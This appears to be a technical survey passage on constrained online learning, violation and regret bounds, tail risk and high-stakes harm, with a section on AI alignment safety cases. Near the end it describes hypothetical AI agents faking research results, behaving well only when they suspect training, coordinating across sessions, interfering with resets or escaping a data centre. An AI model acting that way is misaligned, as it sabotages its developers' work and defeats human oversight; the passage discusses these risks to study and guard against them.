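A learner that sees the whole constraint function after each round does not need a multiplier. It can project onto the constraint it has just seen, so it can violate the constraint only in the first round and in rounds where the constraint changes. If there are K changes and no violation exceeds M, the total violation is at most (K + 1)·M, regardless of the number of rounds.

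This argument conflicts with Liu and colleagues' claim that, with K changes, an adversary can force a violation of order √(KT) on any algorithm. When K is small and T is large, that cannot be true in their setting, where the learner sees each constraint function in full and some action is always safe.

Projecting onto only the latest constraint would leave the learner open to constraints that alternate. The algorithm that Vaze and Sinha proposed in 2025 therefore remembers all of them. Each round has four steps:

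1. The learner plays x_t and then sees the loss f_t and the constraint g_t.
2. It takes a gradient step of length at most D/√t and projects the result onto S_{t−1}, the set of actions that satisfy all constraints from earlier rounds.
3. It removes from S_{t−1} every action that breaks the new constraint, which leaves the set S_t.
4. It projects onto S_t, and the result is the next action x_{t+1}.

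So every action after the first satisfies all the constraints seen so far. A violation occurs only when a new constraint excludes the current action, so repeating an old constraint never causes one. The algorithm has no slow start and no swings, because it returns to the safe set in a single round. With a constant limit of 5 megawatts, it overloads the cable at most once, by at most 5 megawatts for one second, whereas Sinha and Vaze's algorithm causes an overload that lasts 17 hours.

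In exchange, the learner has to store a growing set of constraints and project onto the region that satisfies all of them. It also has to stay within the strictest limits so far, even after they have eased.

Vaze and Sinha's original violation bound depends on the shapes of the sets S_t. It is constant if the sets are balls or axis-parallel boxes. For other shapes, their method switched to the 2024 algorithm if the violation bound grew too large. The 2026 bounds for this algorithm hold without such a switch.

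### Many small violations

The sequence that Balasundaram and colleagues built for their lower bound shows how this algorithm can still accumulate violations. The permitted actions form a disc in the plane. The adversary uses about √T concentric circles inside the disc, with radii that shrink gradually to half the disc's radius.

The action starts on the edge of the disc. The adversary reveals a constraint whose boundary is a straight line touching the next smaller circle. This line cuts a thin cap off the disc, and the action violates the constraint because it lies just inside the cap. The algorithm projects the action onto the line. The losses then pull the action to another point on the outer circle that no cut has removed, and the adversary makes the next cut there. After using up the points on one circle, the adversary continues on the next.

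The shape of the caps determines the number of cuts. A cap of depth h has a width of order √h. The depth here is of order 1/√T, so the width is of order T^(−1/4). One circle therefore has room for about T^(1/4) cuts, and all the circles together for about T^(3/4). Between two cuts, the action must move a distance of order T^(−1/4) in steps of order T^(−1/2), which takes about T^(1/4) rounds.

For T = 100 million, or 3.2 years at one round per second, and leaving out a constant factor, this gives:

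- 10,000 circles with 100 cuts each, so a million violations;
- one violation every 100 rounds, with none in between;
- a size of GD/40,000 for each violation, which adds up to 25·GD.

The violations are tiny and evenly spaced over the run, whereas Sinha and Vaze's algorithm produces a single burst of large overloads on the cable.

In d dimensions, the construction has about T^((d+1)/(2d)) violations, each of order T^(−1/d). In three dimensions, it has about T^(2/3) violations of order T^(−1/3). As d grows, the violations become fewer and larger, and the exponents approach those of √T violations of a fixed size, one every √T rounds. However, the constant in the proof shrinks extremely fast with d and is below 10^(−25) in ten dimensions, where the theorem therefore gives no useful lower bound for runs of realistic length.

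### Few large violations

In the plane, the proof of the upper bound also limits the number of large violations, and this limit does not depend on T. Let p be the distance from the current action to the new safe set S_t. The violation is at most Gp. Draw the line through the nearest safe point at right angles to the direction of projection, and let w be the length of the part of this line that lies inside the old set S_{t−1}. Everything on the action's side of the line is now unsafe. Balasundaram and colleagues prove that the new constraint reduces

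- the area of the safe set by at least pw/2;
- its perimeter by at least √(p² + w²/4) − w/2.

The first quantity is the area of the triangle formed by the action and the two ends of the line segment. The second compares the perimeters with and without the corner at the action.

If w is at most p, the perimeter falls by at least (√5 − 1)/2 times p, or about 0.62p. If w is larger than p, the area falls by more than p²/2. The perimeter is at most πD at the start and the area at most πD²/4, and neither ever grows. The number of rounds in which the action is at distance p or more from the new safe set is therefore at most

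πD/(0.62p) + πD²/(2p²).

For p = D/10, the two terms are about 51 and 157, so at most about 208 such rounds can occur, however long the run is.

For small distances, an inequality from the same proof is stronger. It combines the two measures and shows that the sum of p^(3/2) over all rounds is at most 6.67·D^(3/2). The number of rounds with distance p or more is then at most 6.67·(D/p)^(3/2). Taking the better of the two limits gives:

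| Size of the violation | Maximum number of rounds with a violation at least this large |
|---|---|
| GD | 6 |
| GD/2 | 16 |
| GD/10 | about 208 |
| GD/100 | about 6,700 |
| GD/1,000 | about 211,000 |

The lower-bound sequence fits within these limits because its violations are so small. It has about T^(3/4) distances p of order T^(−1/2), so the sum of p^(3/2) does not grow with T and reaches the geometric limit to within a constant factor.

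The inequality also explains the gap between the bounds of T^(1/4) and T^(1/3). Reaching T^(1/3) would require a violation of order T^(−2/3) in nearly every round. With the circles above, a cut that deep would have a width of order T^(−1/3), but the action moves only about T^(−1/2) per round, which is too little to reach a new point before the next cut. A different sequence might avoid this obstacle, so the true order remains unknown.

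The same inequality limits bursts of violations. Because it covers the whole run, it also covers any part of it, and the argument that gives the T^(1/3) bound works for any W consecutive rounds. The violation within them is at most about 3.54·GD·W^(1/3), wherever they fall in the run. For 1,000 rounds this is about 35·GD. The proof therefore rules out more than six full violations in a row, even after a million rounds without one. The published theorem seemed to permit about 400 in that case because it bounds only the total since the start.

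For example, two cables in the same trench heat each other, so the safe load on one depends on the load on the other. If each load is between 0 and 10 megawatts, D is about 14 megawatts. The pair of loads could be 1.4 megawatts or more from the safe set for at most about 208 seconds over the cables' whole life.

These numbers hold only for two-dimensional actions. Balasundaram and colleagues note that in three or more dimensions, the obvious counterparts, such as volume and surface area, give bounds on the total that are worse than √T.

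Even when the number and size of violations are limited, the environment still determines when they occur. After the first second, the single cable can overload only when its limit drops below its previous minimum. Heat lowers the limit, so this is most likely on the hottest evening so far.

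## What if violations fall at the moments that matter most?

The cumulative violation V_T counts overloads of the same size equally, even when one does far more damage. On the hottest evening, an overload can burn through the cable's insulation and black out a whole district, while the same overload on a cool night may only age the insulation a little.

To measure the damage, let the stakes w_t be the harm that one unit of violation does in round t. The total harm is then

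H_T = w_1·v_1 + w_2·v_2 + … + w_T·v_T.

### The most harm a bound permits

The violation budget C√T is enough for C√T/M full violations of size M. Moving violation from a round with low stakes to one with higher stakes always increases the harm, so the worst arrangement puts full violations in the rounds with the highest stakes:

H_T ≤ M × (the sum of the C√T/M largest stakes).

An anytime bound excludes this arrangement only if the high-stakes rounds come too early in the run.

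Suppose again that T is a million and C = M = 1, so the budget allows 1,000 full violations. Let the stakes be 1,000 in each of the 1,000 seconds of the hottest evening and 1 in every other second.

| Where the full violations fall | Total harm |
|---|---|
| 1,000 cool seconds | 1,000 |
| 1,000 seconds chosen at random | about 2,000 |
| The 1,000 seconds of the hottest evening | 1,000,000 |
| Every second of the run (the bound forbids this) | 1,999,000 |

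In the third row, the controller stays within the limit 99.9% of the time but still does half as much harm as one that never stays within it.

The harm splits into two parts:

H_T = w̄·V_T + T·cov(w, v).

Here w̄ is the average of the stakes, and cov(w, v) is their covariance with the violations, which is positive if larger violations tend to fall in rounds with higher stakes. A violation bound makes the first term small relative to T, but it limits the second only through the worst case above. The guarantee for a round drawn at random has the same limitation, because every round is equally likely to be drawn, whatever its stakes.

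Real stakes rarely take only two values. Statisticians often model quantities with a few very large values, such as storm damage, with a Pareto law. Under this law, the share of rounds with stakes above x is (w_min/x)^α, where w_min is the smallest stake and α is greater than 1. When α is smaller, a few rounds account for more of the total stakes.

The share p of rounds with the highest stakes then accounts for a share p^(1−1/α) of all stakes. These rounds have stakes above p^(−1/α) times w_min. Stakes above any threshold follow a Pareto law with the same α, so the average stake in these rounds is p^(−1/α) times the overall average. Multiplying by p gives their share of all stakes.

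The next table applies this to the worst case with C = M. Each share is the harm the bound permits divided by the harm from a full violation in every round.

| Stakes | Share for T = 1 million | Share for T = 100 million | Increase in T that cuts the share tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal in all rounds | 0.1% | 0.01% | 100 times |
| α = 3 | 1% | 0.2% | 1,000 times |
| α = 2 | 3% | 1% | 10,000 times |
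| α = 1.5 | 10% | 5% | 1 million times |
| α = 1.16 | 39% | 28% | about 300 trillion times |

At α = 1.16, a fifth of the rounds carries 80% of the stakes, which is the 80/20 rule. The share of harm still tends to zero as T grows, but far too slowly to help in practice. These percentages describe the Pareto distribution, and a single run can differ from them. For example, the largest of a million stakes typically makes up about 3% of the total.

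### Why violations and high stakes may coincide

In practice, the conditions that cause violations often also make them dangerous. The expected harm can then be larger than w̄·V_T, which is roughly what it would be if violations were unrelated to the stakes, so a small average violation is not necessarily reassuring.

Violations may fall at the worst moments partly because dangerous conditions are often rare, so the learner has little experience of them. For example, the learner that projects onto all past constraints overloads the single cable only when the limit reaches a new low. If each day's lowest limit were drawn independently from the same distribution, ten years would contain about nine days with record lows on average, and every overload would fall on one of them. If heat both lowers the limit and raises the stakes, each overload comes when the stakes are at their highest so far.

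An opponent can also choose when to attack. A saboteur who wants a blackout will attack the cable's controller on the hottest evening, and the adversary in the regret proofs can also wait for such a moment.

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes similar problems for AI systems. Developers often try to find inputs that make a system behave catastrophically and then train the system on them, but users may later search for such inputs with more resources than the developers had. A capable system with harmful goals might also behave well whenever it suspects it is in training and wait for a real opportunity, in which case the learner would choose when the violations happen.

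Protection systems are a simpler case because their constraint matters only in an emergency. Suppose a relay checks a power line every second and must cut the current during a fault. A relay that never trips violates this constraint only during faults. If faults occupy at most 1,000 of a million seconds, its cumulative violation is at most 1,000, which is within the budget. Its average violation is at most 0.001 even though it failed in every emergency.

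### Harm that cannot be undone

Adding up harm assumes that the run continues after each violation. But a burnt-out cable does not get another million rounds. Suppose that a violation v_t destroys the system with probability q·v_t, given that it has survived so far. The probability of surviving the whole run is

(1 − q·v_1)(1 − q·v_2)…(1 − q·v_T) ≤ e^(−q·V_T),

because 1 − x is never larger than e^(−x). If q is 0.01 and V_T is 1,000, the chance of survival is at most about 0.00005.

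A longer horizon makes this worse. If the run uses up a budget of √T, the probability of survival is at most 0.37 after 10,000 rounds, 0.00005 after a million and about 10^(−43) after 100 million. Over the same range, the average violation falls from 0.01 to 0.0001.

The probability of survival is also at least 1 − q·V_T. With q = 0.01, guaranteeing a 99% chance of survival this way means keeping V_T at or below 1 for the whole run, which a constant bound can ensure but a bound that grows with T cannot. The projecting learner overloads the single cable by at most 10 megawatt-seconds in total, which is one unit here, so the cable survives with a probability of at least 99% however long the run lasts.

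When the stakes vary, the probability of destruction in round t becomes q·w_t·v_t, and H_T replaces V_T in the exponent. With the stakes from the first example and q = 0.00001, the chance of surviving a thousand full violations is 99% if they fall in cool seconds and at most 0.005% if they fall on the hottest evening.

### Replacing the sum by a product

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) builds this kind of risk into the learning problem. In each round, the agent sees an input and either picks an action or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. For the cable, the input could be the weather and the demand, and the mentor could be an experienced operator. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The product of all the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe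 throughout.

Regret in this model is the mentor's product minus the agent's product. Plaut and colleagues require it to tend to zero as T grows. This requirement is much stronger than sublinear regret, which lets the total grow as long as the average per round tends to zero. They also want the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question to tend to zero, so that the agent becomes self-sufficient. The agent never sees the payoffs, because in reality people observe whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was.

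The paper's first result is that if the number of questions grows more slowly than T, the regret tends to 1 in the worst case, meaning the mentor is safe and the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe. This holds even if the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent knows them all in advance.

The proof divides the inputs into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a slight risk, and knowing which is safe in one section gives no information about the next. Suppose there are a million rounds and 10,000 sections, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. It asks no questions in at least 9,000 sections, so it has to guess there and is wrong about half the time. In one version of the proof, the probability that a wrong guess is fatal is at most 1 in 20,000, and 1 in 40,000 on average. The agent makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, so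 its probability of surviving is roughly 0.00001.

The positive result needs further assumptions:

- The mentor has a fixed policy and is almost always safe. The agent is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as the mentor, so a reckless mentor makes the guarantee worthless.
- Advice carries over between similar inputs. Using the mentor's action for input x′ at input x raises the risk by at most L times the distance between them. Plaut and colleagues call this local generalization.
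- The agent knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's, and this class is simple enough to learn in ordinary online learning. For some classes, the inputs must also be random enough that they do not concentrate in a tiny region.

The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and updates these weights by querying the mentor at random times. It usually follows a policy drawn according to the weights, which limits the number of mistakes. To limit how bad each mistake can be, it checks before acting whether the mentor has ever chosen the proposed action for a nearby input, and if not, it asks the mentor.

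If each input is a single number, L = 1, and the agent runs for a million rounds, then ignoring constants and logarithms it makes about 100 mistakes, each with a risk of at most 0.0001. The total extra risk, or regret, is about 0.01, and the agent asks about 100,000 questions. For inputs of n numbers, the regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), again ignoring logarithms. With ten numbers and a million rounds, the regret is about 0.5 and the agent asks about 720,000 questions. Reducing the regret to 0.01 would take 10^42 rounds. The theorem shows that safe learning is possible under these assumptions, but the guarantee it proves is practical only for very simple inputs.

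The later paper *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) adds ordinary rewards. It illustrates the difficulty with a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one first action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without help, no learner can know which to choose. Some definitions of regret even count an agent in Hell as successful, because they compare it only with other agents in the same situation, and all actions in Hell are equally bad.

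The later paper instead compares the agent with a mentor who started from the same state and chose their own actions. When the agent can ask the mentor for help, its regret and its number of questions both grow more slowly than T. Sublinear regret alone would still allow the agent to fall into Hell shortly before the end of the run, when few rounds remain in which to add regret. However, the proof starts from algorithms that already satisfy the earlier model's catastrophe guarantee.

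### Weighting the constraint

If the learner observes the stakes w_t along with the constraint g_t, an obvious fix is to replace g_t with w_t·g_t. The violation in round t is then w_t·v_t, so a bound on cumulative violation becomes a bound on cumulative harm.

The drawback of weighting is a larger constant. Weighting multiplies the slope of the constraint by up to w_max, the largest stake, and C is usually proportional to this slope, so the new bound is H_T ≤ w_max·C√T. With the stakes from the first example, this bound is 1,000,000, the same as the worst case for the unweighted constraint.

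Weighting the constraints by their stakes does not strengthen the theorem's guarantee. No stake exceeds w_max, so H_T is at most w_max·V_T, and the original bound already gives H_T ≤ w_max·C√T. Weighting may still improve the behaviour of a learner that uses penalties, because violations in high-stakes rounds then have more influence on its later actions. It does not change a learner that projects onto past constraints, because w_t·g_t(x) ≤ 0 and g_t(x) ≤ 0 permit the same actions whenever w_t is positive.

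### Guarantees for chosen rounds

Another approach is to name the important rounds and require good performance on each named subset. *From External to Internal Regret* (Blum and Mansour, 2007) does this for regret with a finite list of actions. A time-selection function gives each round a weight between 0 and 1. It can give hot evenings a weight of 1 and all other rounds a weight of 0, or it can equal the stakes divided by w_max.

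Their algorithm keeps a score for each action on each subset of rounds. The score grows when the action would have done better than the learner in the rounds of that subset. In each round, the learner draws an action with probability proportional to its total score over the subsets that include that round. The sum of all scores never rises above its starting value, so no single score can become very large. The learner therefore cannot do much worse than any action on any subset.

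With N actions and J subsets, the learner's excess loss on a subset is of order √(L·log(NJ)) + log(NJ), where L is the loss of the best action on that subset. If losses lie between 0 and 1, L is at most the number of rounds in the subset. For 1,000 hot seconds, ten actions and 1,000 subsets, the main term is about 100. A bound of √T for the whole run would be 1,000, which gives no information about those seconds because the loss over them can't exceed 1,000 anyway.

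The main term grows slowly with the number of subsets. With ten actions, going from one subset to a million multiplies it by only about 2.6. Khot and Ponnuswami (2008), in *Minimizing Wide Range Regret with Time Selection Functions*, extend this slow growth to comparisons with more complicated rules, such as "whenever you chose a, choose b instead". They suggest thinking of each time-selection function as a person who considers some days more important than others.

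These theorems cover a single loss. To limit violations, a designer can use the violation as the loss. If one of the ten actions never violates the constraint, L is zero and only the log(NJ) term remains. The expected violation on each of the 1,000 subsets is then at most about 9 full violations, up to a constant factor. However, this loss doesn't reward the learner for sending power through the cable.

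Forecasting has a similar problem with averages. Conformal prediction turns forecasts into ranges that should contain the true value at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022) point out in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* that a forecaster can reach this rate without knowing anything. For the cable, it could predict "between 0 and 10 megawatts", which covers every possible value, on nine days out of ten and an empty range on the tenth. Every forecast is useless even though the average is correct, and the empty one may fall on the hottest day.

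Real methods can come close to this. Bastani and colleagues tested a standard method on 20 years of stock returns, arranged from easiest to hardest to predict. On most days, the method gave the full range of possible values as its prediction.

Their own method has to reach the target rate on every subset the user names. It has to do this separately for wide and narrow ranges, which rules out the trick with full and empty ranges. On n rounds from one subset with ranges of similar width, the error in the rate is of order 1/√n, up to logarithms. An earlier bound was of order √T/n. For 1,000 rounds out of a million, the first expression is about 0.03 and the second is 1, which is no guarantee.

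The constant also matters here, because it grows with the square root of the number of subsets times the number of width levels. With 20 subsets and 40 levels, the proved error bound for 1,000 rounds is above 1 and therefore meaningless. The method did much better than this bound in a simulation with 20 overlapping groups, reaching the target rate in each group.

Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth (2025), in *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction*, show that low regret alone does not give correct coverage on subsets, even when the data are random draws from a fixed distribution. They prove that a simple gradient method keeps the cumulative coverage error on each subset at order √T, and that the method cannot guarantee a better order when rounds can have fractional weights. So a subset of 1,000 rounds in a million again gets no useful guarantee. In their experiments,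 which did not use fractional weights, the quantity that controls the error grew much more slowly than √T.

All these methods require the learner to know at the start of a round whether that round belongs to a subset. "Evenings with a forecast above 35 degrees" is a valid subset, but "the hottest evening of the year" is not, because nobody knows which evening that was until the year is over. Listing every possible subset would not help, because a run of T rounds has 2^T subsets. The logarithm of that number is about 0.69·T, so Blum and Mansour's bound would become proportional to T. Very small subsets also remain unprotected. With ten actions and 1,000 subsets, log(NJ) is about 9, so the theorem guarantees little for a subset of nine rounds or fewer.

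Naming subsets therefore works for dangers that people can foresee and describe, but it gives little protection against an opponent who picks a moment outside those subsets. A subset can also be a stretch of consecutive rounds, which leads to window guarantees.

### Low stakes and high stakes in AI alignment

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, divide their problem in a similar way. In *Low-Stakes Alignment* (2021), Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care only about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it.

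His formal version has the same form as the bounds above. Let ρ be the most value that any single decision can lose, and let k be the number of decisions made before retraining takes effect. The goal is to come within O(ρk√T) of the value that an aligned system would achieve. The loss from a decision includes all its later consequences, assuming that the system acts well from then on, so an irreversible mistake counts in full and makes ρ very large.

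For example, let k = 1,000 and T = 1,000,000, leaving out the constant. If ρ, the most that one decision can lose, is a billionth of everything at stake, the bound is 0.1% of the total. If ρ is a thousandth of the total, the bound is 1,000 times the total, so it gives no protection.

There is a good case for starting with low stakes. When conditions change, the system may do badly for a while, but developers can train it on the new data, and the mistakes it makes in the meantime do little harm. Developers then don't have to anticipate every dangerous input and can concentrate on giving the system a good objective, which Christiano considers a real part of the full problem and easier to state precisely. The regret bound holds only for convex losses, which neural networks do not have, but he gives informal reasons to expect them to behave similarly.

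Designers can also limit the harm a violation can do. If a fuse cuts the power after a few seconds of overload, the result is a short outage instead of a burnt cable, and the long-run average becomes much more useful to the operator. But the fuse is itself a protection system, so its own average performance is not enough to rely on.

Disaster is still possible when stakes are low in this sense. The definition requires that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt their training or take control of resources, but Christiano notes that things could get worse in thousands of small steps that people do not understand. A regret bound helps only if the objective measures the damage from each step.

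*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) shows how a safety argument can depend on low stakes. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper's example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by faking results. Developers train the agent through debates, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a judge decides who is right.

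The argument has four main claims. First, training has taught the agent to debate well. Second, an agent that debates well gives wrong answers in at most a small share ε of cases. Third, continued training during use keeps the error rate near this level. Fourth, errors at this rate cannot add up to an unacceptable outcome.

For the last claim, Buhl and colleagues assume that every error is as harmful as possible and that successful sabotage takes at least Z bad actions. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a paper. A separate version of the model checks the paper through repeated debates, and developers reset the data centre before the next session. Developers then have to show that the agent cannot take Z bad actions in one session.

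Suppose a session has 10,000 actions, ε is 0.001 and Z is 30. The expected number of errors is 10, and if errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more is about 1 in 4 million. But if ε is only an average over 1,000 sessions, it permits 10,000 errors in total, enough to make every action in one session an error. The error rate must therefore hold within each session for the argument to work. Buhl and colleagues say that the argument also fails if sessions can coordinate, and that the agent might interfere with the resets.

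They also give a continuous version of the claim, with a regret bound of order ρk√T + ρεT. The second term grows in proportion to T because training never removes all errors. With k = 10 and ε = 0.01, it overtakes the first term after about a million actions. From then on, the average harm per action that the bound permits hardly falls, so the case depends on small ρ and ε rather than on a vanishing average.

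Buhl and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They do not consider the argument strong with current techniques, and they expect the low-stakes assumption to fail for the most dangerous superhuman systems. In high-stakes settings, the last two claims fail because a few errors can be disastrous before retraining corrects them. Buhl and colleagues still see a use for the approach, since carefully restricted early systems could help with the research needed to make later ones safe. They also suggest applying the training to candidate actions before the system carries them out.

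*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that alignment safety cases tend to justify a finished system, whereas established practice in safety-critical industries is to use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. The criticism only partly fits the debate sketch, because the sketch relies on the sandbox, the resets and continued training during use. But the sketch works through only one way of causing harm, false research papers, and leaves malicious code and escape from the data centre to similar arguments.

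In high-stakes settings, developers need to know how likely a catastrophic action is, even if they have never seen one. Testing may miss such actions. If a system acts catastrophically on one input in 100 million, a million test inputs have a 1% chance of exposing the problem, but a billion inputs in use will almost certainly trigger it. The Alignment Research Center wants to estimate such probabilities from a network's internal structure. For example, if a catastrophic action required 20 independent internal features to be active together, each with probability 1 in 100, the estimate would be 10^(−40). When the centre described this approach, its methods had not yet outperformed a standard technique that samples rare inputs more often and corrects for the oversampling.

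## Does the bound hold in every run?

It does if chance plays no part. Most of the bounds so far concern constraints that an adversary chooses and learners that never act at random. Those theorems contain no probabilities, so they hold in every run in which their assumptions hold. Chance enters when the constraints are random draws, when the learner picks actions at random, or when its measurements are noisy. Theorems for these cases often limit only the expected total, which is the average over all possible runs:

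E[V_T] ≤ C√T.

### Rare runs that fail completely

Suppose that with probability p a learner has a full violation in every round, and that otherwise it has none. Its expected cumulative violation is p·M·T, so the bound permits

p = C/(M√T).

For a million rounds with C = M = 1, one run in 1,000 can violate the limit in every round if the other 999 never do. In that one run, the cable carries 10 megawatts too much for all 12 days. A bound of the same size that held in every run would limit violations of that size to a total of 17 minutes per run.

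A longer horizon makes such runs less likely but longer. At 100 million rounds, p falls to one in 10,000, and a failed run lasts 3.2 years.

Markov's inequality shows that the bound permits nothing worse than this. Since V_T is never negative, runs with a total of a or more contribute at least a times their probability to the average, so

P(V_T ≥ a) ≤ E[V_T]/a ≤ C√T/a.

In the example, the total reaches 10,000 in at most 10% of runs, 100,000 in at most 1%, and the maximum of a million in at most 0.1%.

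The inequality does not apply to net violation, which can be negative. Slack in one run can cancel violation in another. If constraint values lie between −1 and 1, for example, the value could be 1 in every round of half the runs and −1 in every round of the other half, and the expected net violation would be zero. Yu and colleagues' first theorem for randomly drawn constraints bounds this expected net violation.

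### Unlucky starts

Some well-known algorithms fail in this way. The clearest evidence comes from multi-armed bandits, where a learner repeatedly chooses among a few options and sees only the reward of the one it chose. Regret here is the total shortfall in average reward compared with always choosing the best option.

A standard method, UCB ("upper confidence bound"), gives each option an optimistic score and picks the option with the highest score. The score is the option's average reward so far plus a bonus, which shrinks as the learner tries the option more often and grows slowly with time. The best versions have expected regret of order log T, with the smallest possible constant.

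For example, suppose one medical treatment succeeds in 60% of patients and another in 50%. In a version called KL-UCB, a treatment that has failed in all n trials has a score of about 1 − t^(−1/n) in round t. This score stays below 50% until about round 2^n, so each further failure of the better treatment doubles the wait before its next trial. If its first 20 trials all fail, only about 20 of the first million patients receive it, and about 100,000 fewer patients recover than if everyone had received it. The probability of 20 such failures is 0.4^20, or about 1 in 90 million.

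Another standard method, successive elimination, permanently drops an option once it looks clearly worse than another, so a few unlucky trials can eliminate the best option.

When rewards can take any value, a few extremely bad early rewards can have the same effect as a long series of failures. *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2021) studies algorithms with the best possible expected regret. For most continuous reward distributions in the families it considers, the probability of regret above x is roughly 1/x, even when x is a fixed share of T. Markov's inequality limits the probability of regret that large to order (log T)/T, so these algorithms come close to the worst that their expected regret permits. The 1/x estimate describes only the exponent, and actual probabilities can differ from it by large factors.

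Tuning for expected regret does little to prevent rare runs with very high regret, because a regret of T with probability 1/T adds only 1 to the average. Fan and Glynn show, however, that doubling exploration lowers the probability that regret exceeds x from about 1/x to about 1/x² or less.

The 1/x law doesn't always hold. *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (Panda and Agrawal, 2026) shows that the law's main condition fails for two common classes of rewards, including rewards confined to a fixed range. In the treatment example, where each reward is a success or a failure, the paper's general formula gives a probability of about x^(−1.32).

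### Making failed runs rarer

An algorithm cannot have both low expected regret on every problem and very rare failures. *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-tailed Risk* (Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu, 2022) proves that if an algorithm's expected regret is of order log T on every problem, its worst-case probability of regret proportional to T falls no faster than some fixed power of 1/T. The result applies to standard UCB, successive elimination and Thompson sampling, which picks each option with the probability that it is best given the data so far.

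Underestimating the noise makes failures much more likely. If the noise has twice the standard deviation that UCB was tuned for, the probability of failure falls no faster than about T^(−1/4), where T is the number of rounds. Ignoring constants, that is 3% for a million rounds, compared with one in a million when UCB is tuned for the correct noise level.

Simchi-Levi and colleagues change the bonus. After n trials of an option, the standard bonus is σ√(η·ln T/n), where σ is the noise level and η a tuning constant. Theirs is

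σ√(η·T·ln T)/n,

which is larger by a factor of √(T/n). With two options, the algorithm keeps trying both for roughly the first √T rounds, whatever rewards it sees. Later the bonus shrinks faster than the standard one.

With this bonus, the probability of regret proportional to T is exponentially small in √T. No algorithm whose worst-case expected regret is of order √T can improve on that rate. For example, with two options, σ = 1, η = 4 and a million rounds, the formula gives a probability below 10^(−33) that regret exceeds 200,000. But the bonus also makes expected regret of order √T even on easy problems, where standard UCB's is of order log T.

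They also simulated two options with average rewards of 0.2 and 0.8 over 500 rounds, with 5,000 runs for each algorithm and setting. The standard algorithms had a distinct group of runs with a total reward near 100, the average for choosing the worse option in every round. With the smallest bonus, standard UCB averaged a total reward of 350. If every run earned about 400 or 100, that average would mean one run in six was stuck with the worse option.

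UCB with the new bonus had almost no such runs and averaged 393 at its best setting. Standard UCB averaged 390 with a larger bonus, so tuning removed most of the difference in the average. The new bonus can also be too large. With four options, the average reward fell from 371 to 310 as it grew.

*Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits* (Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu, 2023), a later paper, works out how much an algorithm can reduce the probability of very large regret by accepting higher expected regret. If expected regret on any fixed problem is of order T^β, the lowest achievable probability of a much larger regret x is about exp(−T^β) when the algorithm knows the horizon T, and about exp(−x^β) when it does not. For β = 1/4 and a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the lowest achievable probability of regret above 10,000 is about 10^(−14) with a known horizon and 1 in 22,000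 with an unknown one.

All these results concern regret, and they depend on the learner seeing only the outcomes of its own choices. A learner that sees the whole constraint function after each round also learns about actions it did not take, so it can still find out that an action is safe after a few unlucky trials.

The results carry over when the learner can find out whether an option is safe only by trying it. Suppose that one cooling system lets the cable overheat in 40% of rounds and another in 50%. If each overheating counts as a loss of one, regret is the expected number of extra violations, and the treatment example applies unchanged. If the better system instead never lets the cable overheat, it can look unsafe in its first few trials only if the sensor is noisy.

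### High-probability bounds

A high-probability bound limits the total to some value B with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small failure probability. Markov's inequality turns any expected bound into one with B = C√T/δ. More careful proofs often replace 1/δ with its logarithm, which makes a large difference. For a million rounds with C = M = 1:

| Failure probability δ | √T/δ | √T·ln(1/δ) |
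|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 2,300 |
| 0.01 | 100,000 | 4,600 |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 (no limit) | 6,900 |
| 0.000001 | no limit | 13,800 |

The bound doesn't limit what happens in the remaining runs. Dann and colleagues demonstrate this with an algorithm that follows a bad policy forever with probability δ and the best policy forever otherwise. It satisfies any regret bound that may fail with probability δ, even one that covers all horizons at once. But if the bad policy adds ε regret per episode, the expected regret is δεT, which is linear in T.

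The same construction works for violations. With δ = 0.001, one run in 1,000 can again fail from start to finish. An expected bound forces this share to shrink as the horizon grows, but a high-probability bound with a fixed δ does not. A designer can fix this by setting δ = 1/T. The failed runs then add at most M to the expected violation, and if the bound scales with ln(1/δ), that factor becomes only ln T, about 14 for a million rounds.

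Some algorithms need δ as an input. For these algorithms, a guarantee for δ = 0.01 doesn't limit what happens in the worst 1% of runs. If one algorithm with fixed settings satisfies the bound for every δ, runs with very large cumulative violation must be very rare.

The answer also depends on whether the bound covers each horizon separately or all horizons together. If a bound of C√t holds with probability 99% at each round t separately, different runs can break it at different times. Suppose the runs are divided into 100 equal groups, and each run has all its violations in one burst, totalling 2C√t, at its group's own time t. Those runs exceed the bound until round 4t. If the next group's burst comes after that, every run exceeds the bound at some point, although at most 1% of runs do so at any one time.

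### Regret and violation together

A useful guarantee has to limit regret and violation in the same run. Zhang, Zhang and Mo (2026), in *Noise-Adaptive High-Probability Regret Bounds for Online Convex Optimization*, write that nobody had established such a guarantee for constraints drawn at random. They prove one whose violation bound contains the term √T/(ζδ), where ζ is the margin by which some action satisfies the constraints on average. The factor 1/δ comes from Markov's inequality. If ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, this term is a million for a million rounds, ignoring the constant. They describe replacing 1/δ with log(1/δ) as an open problem.

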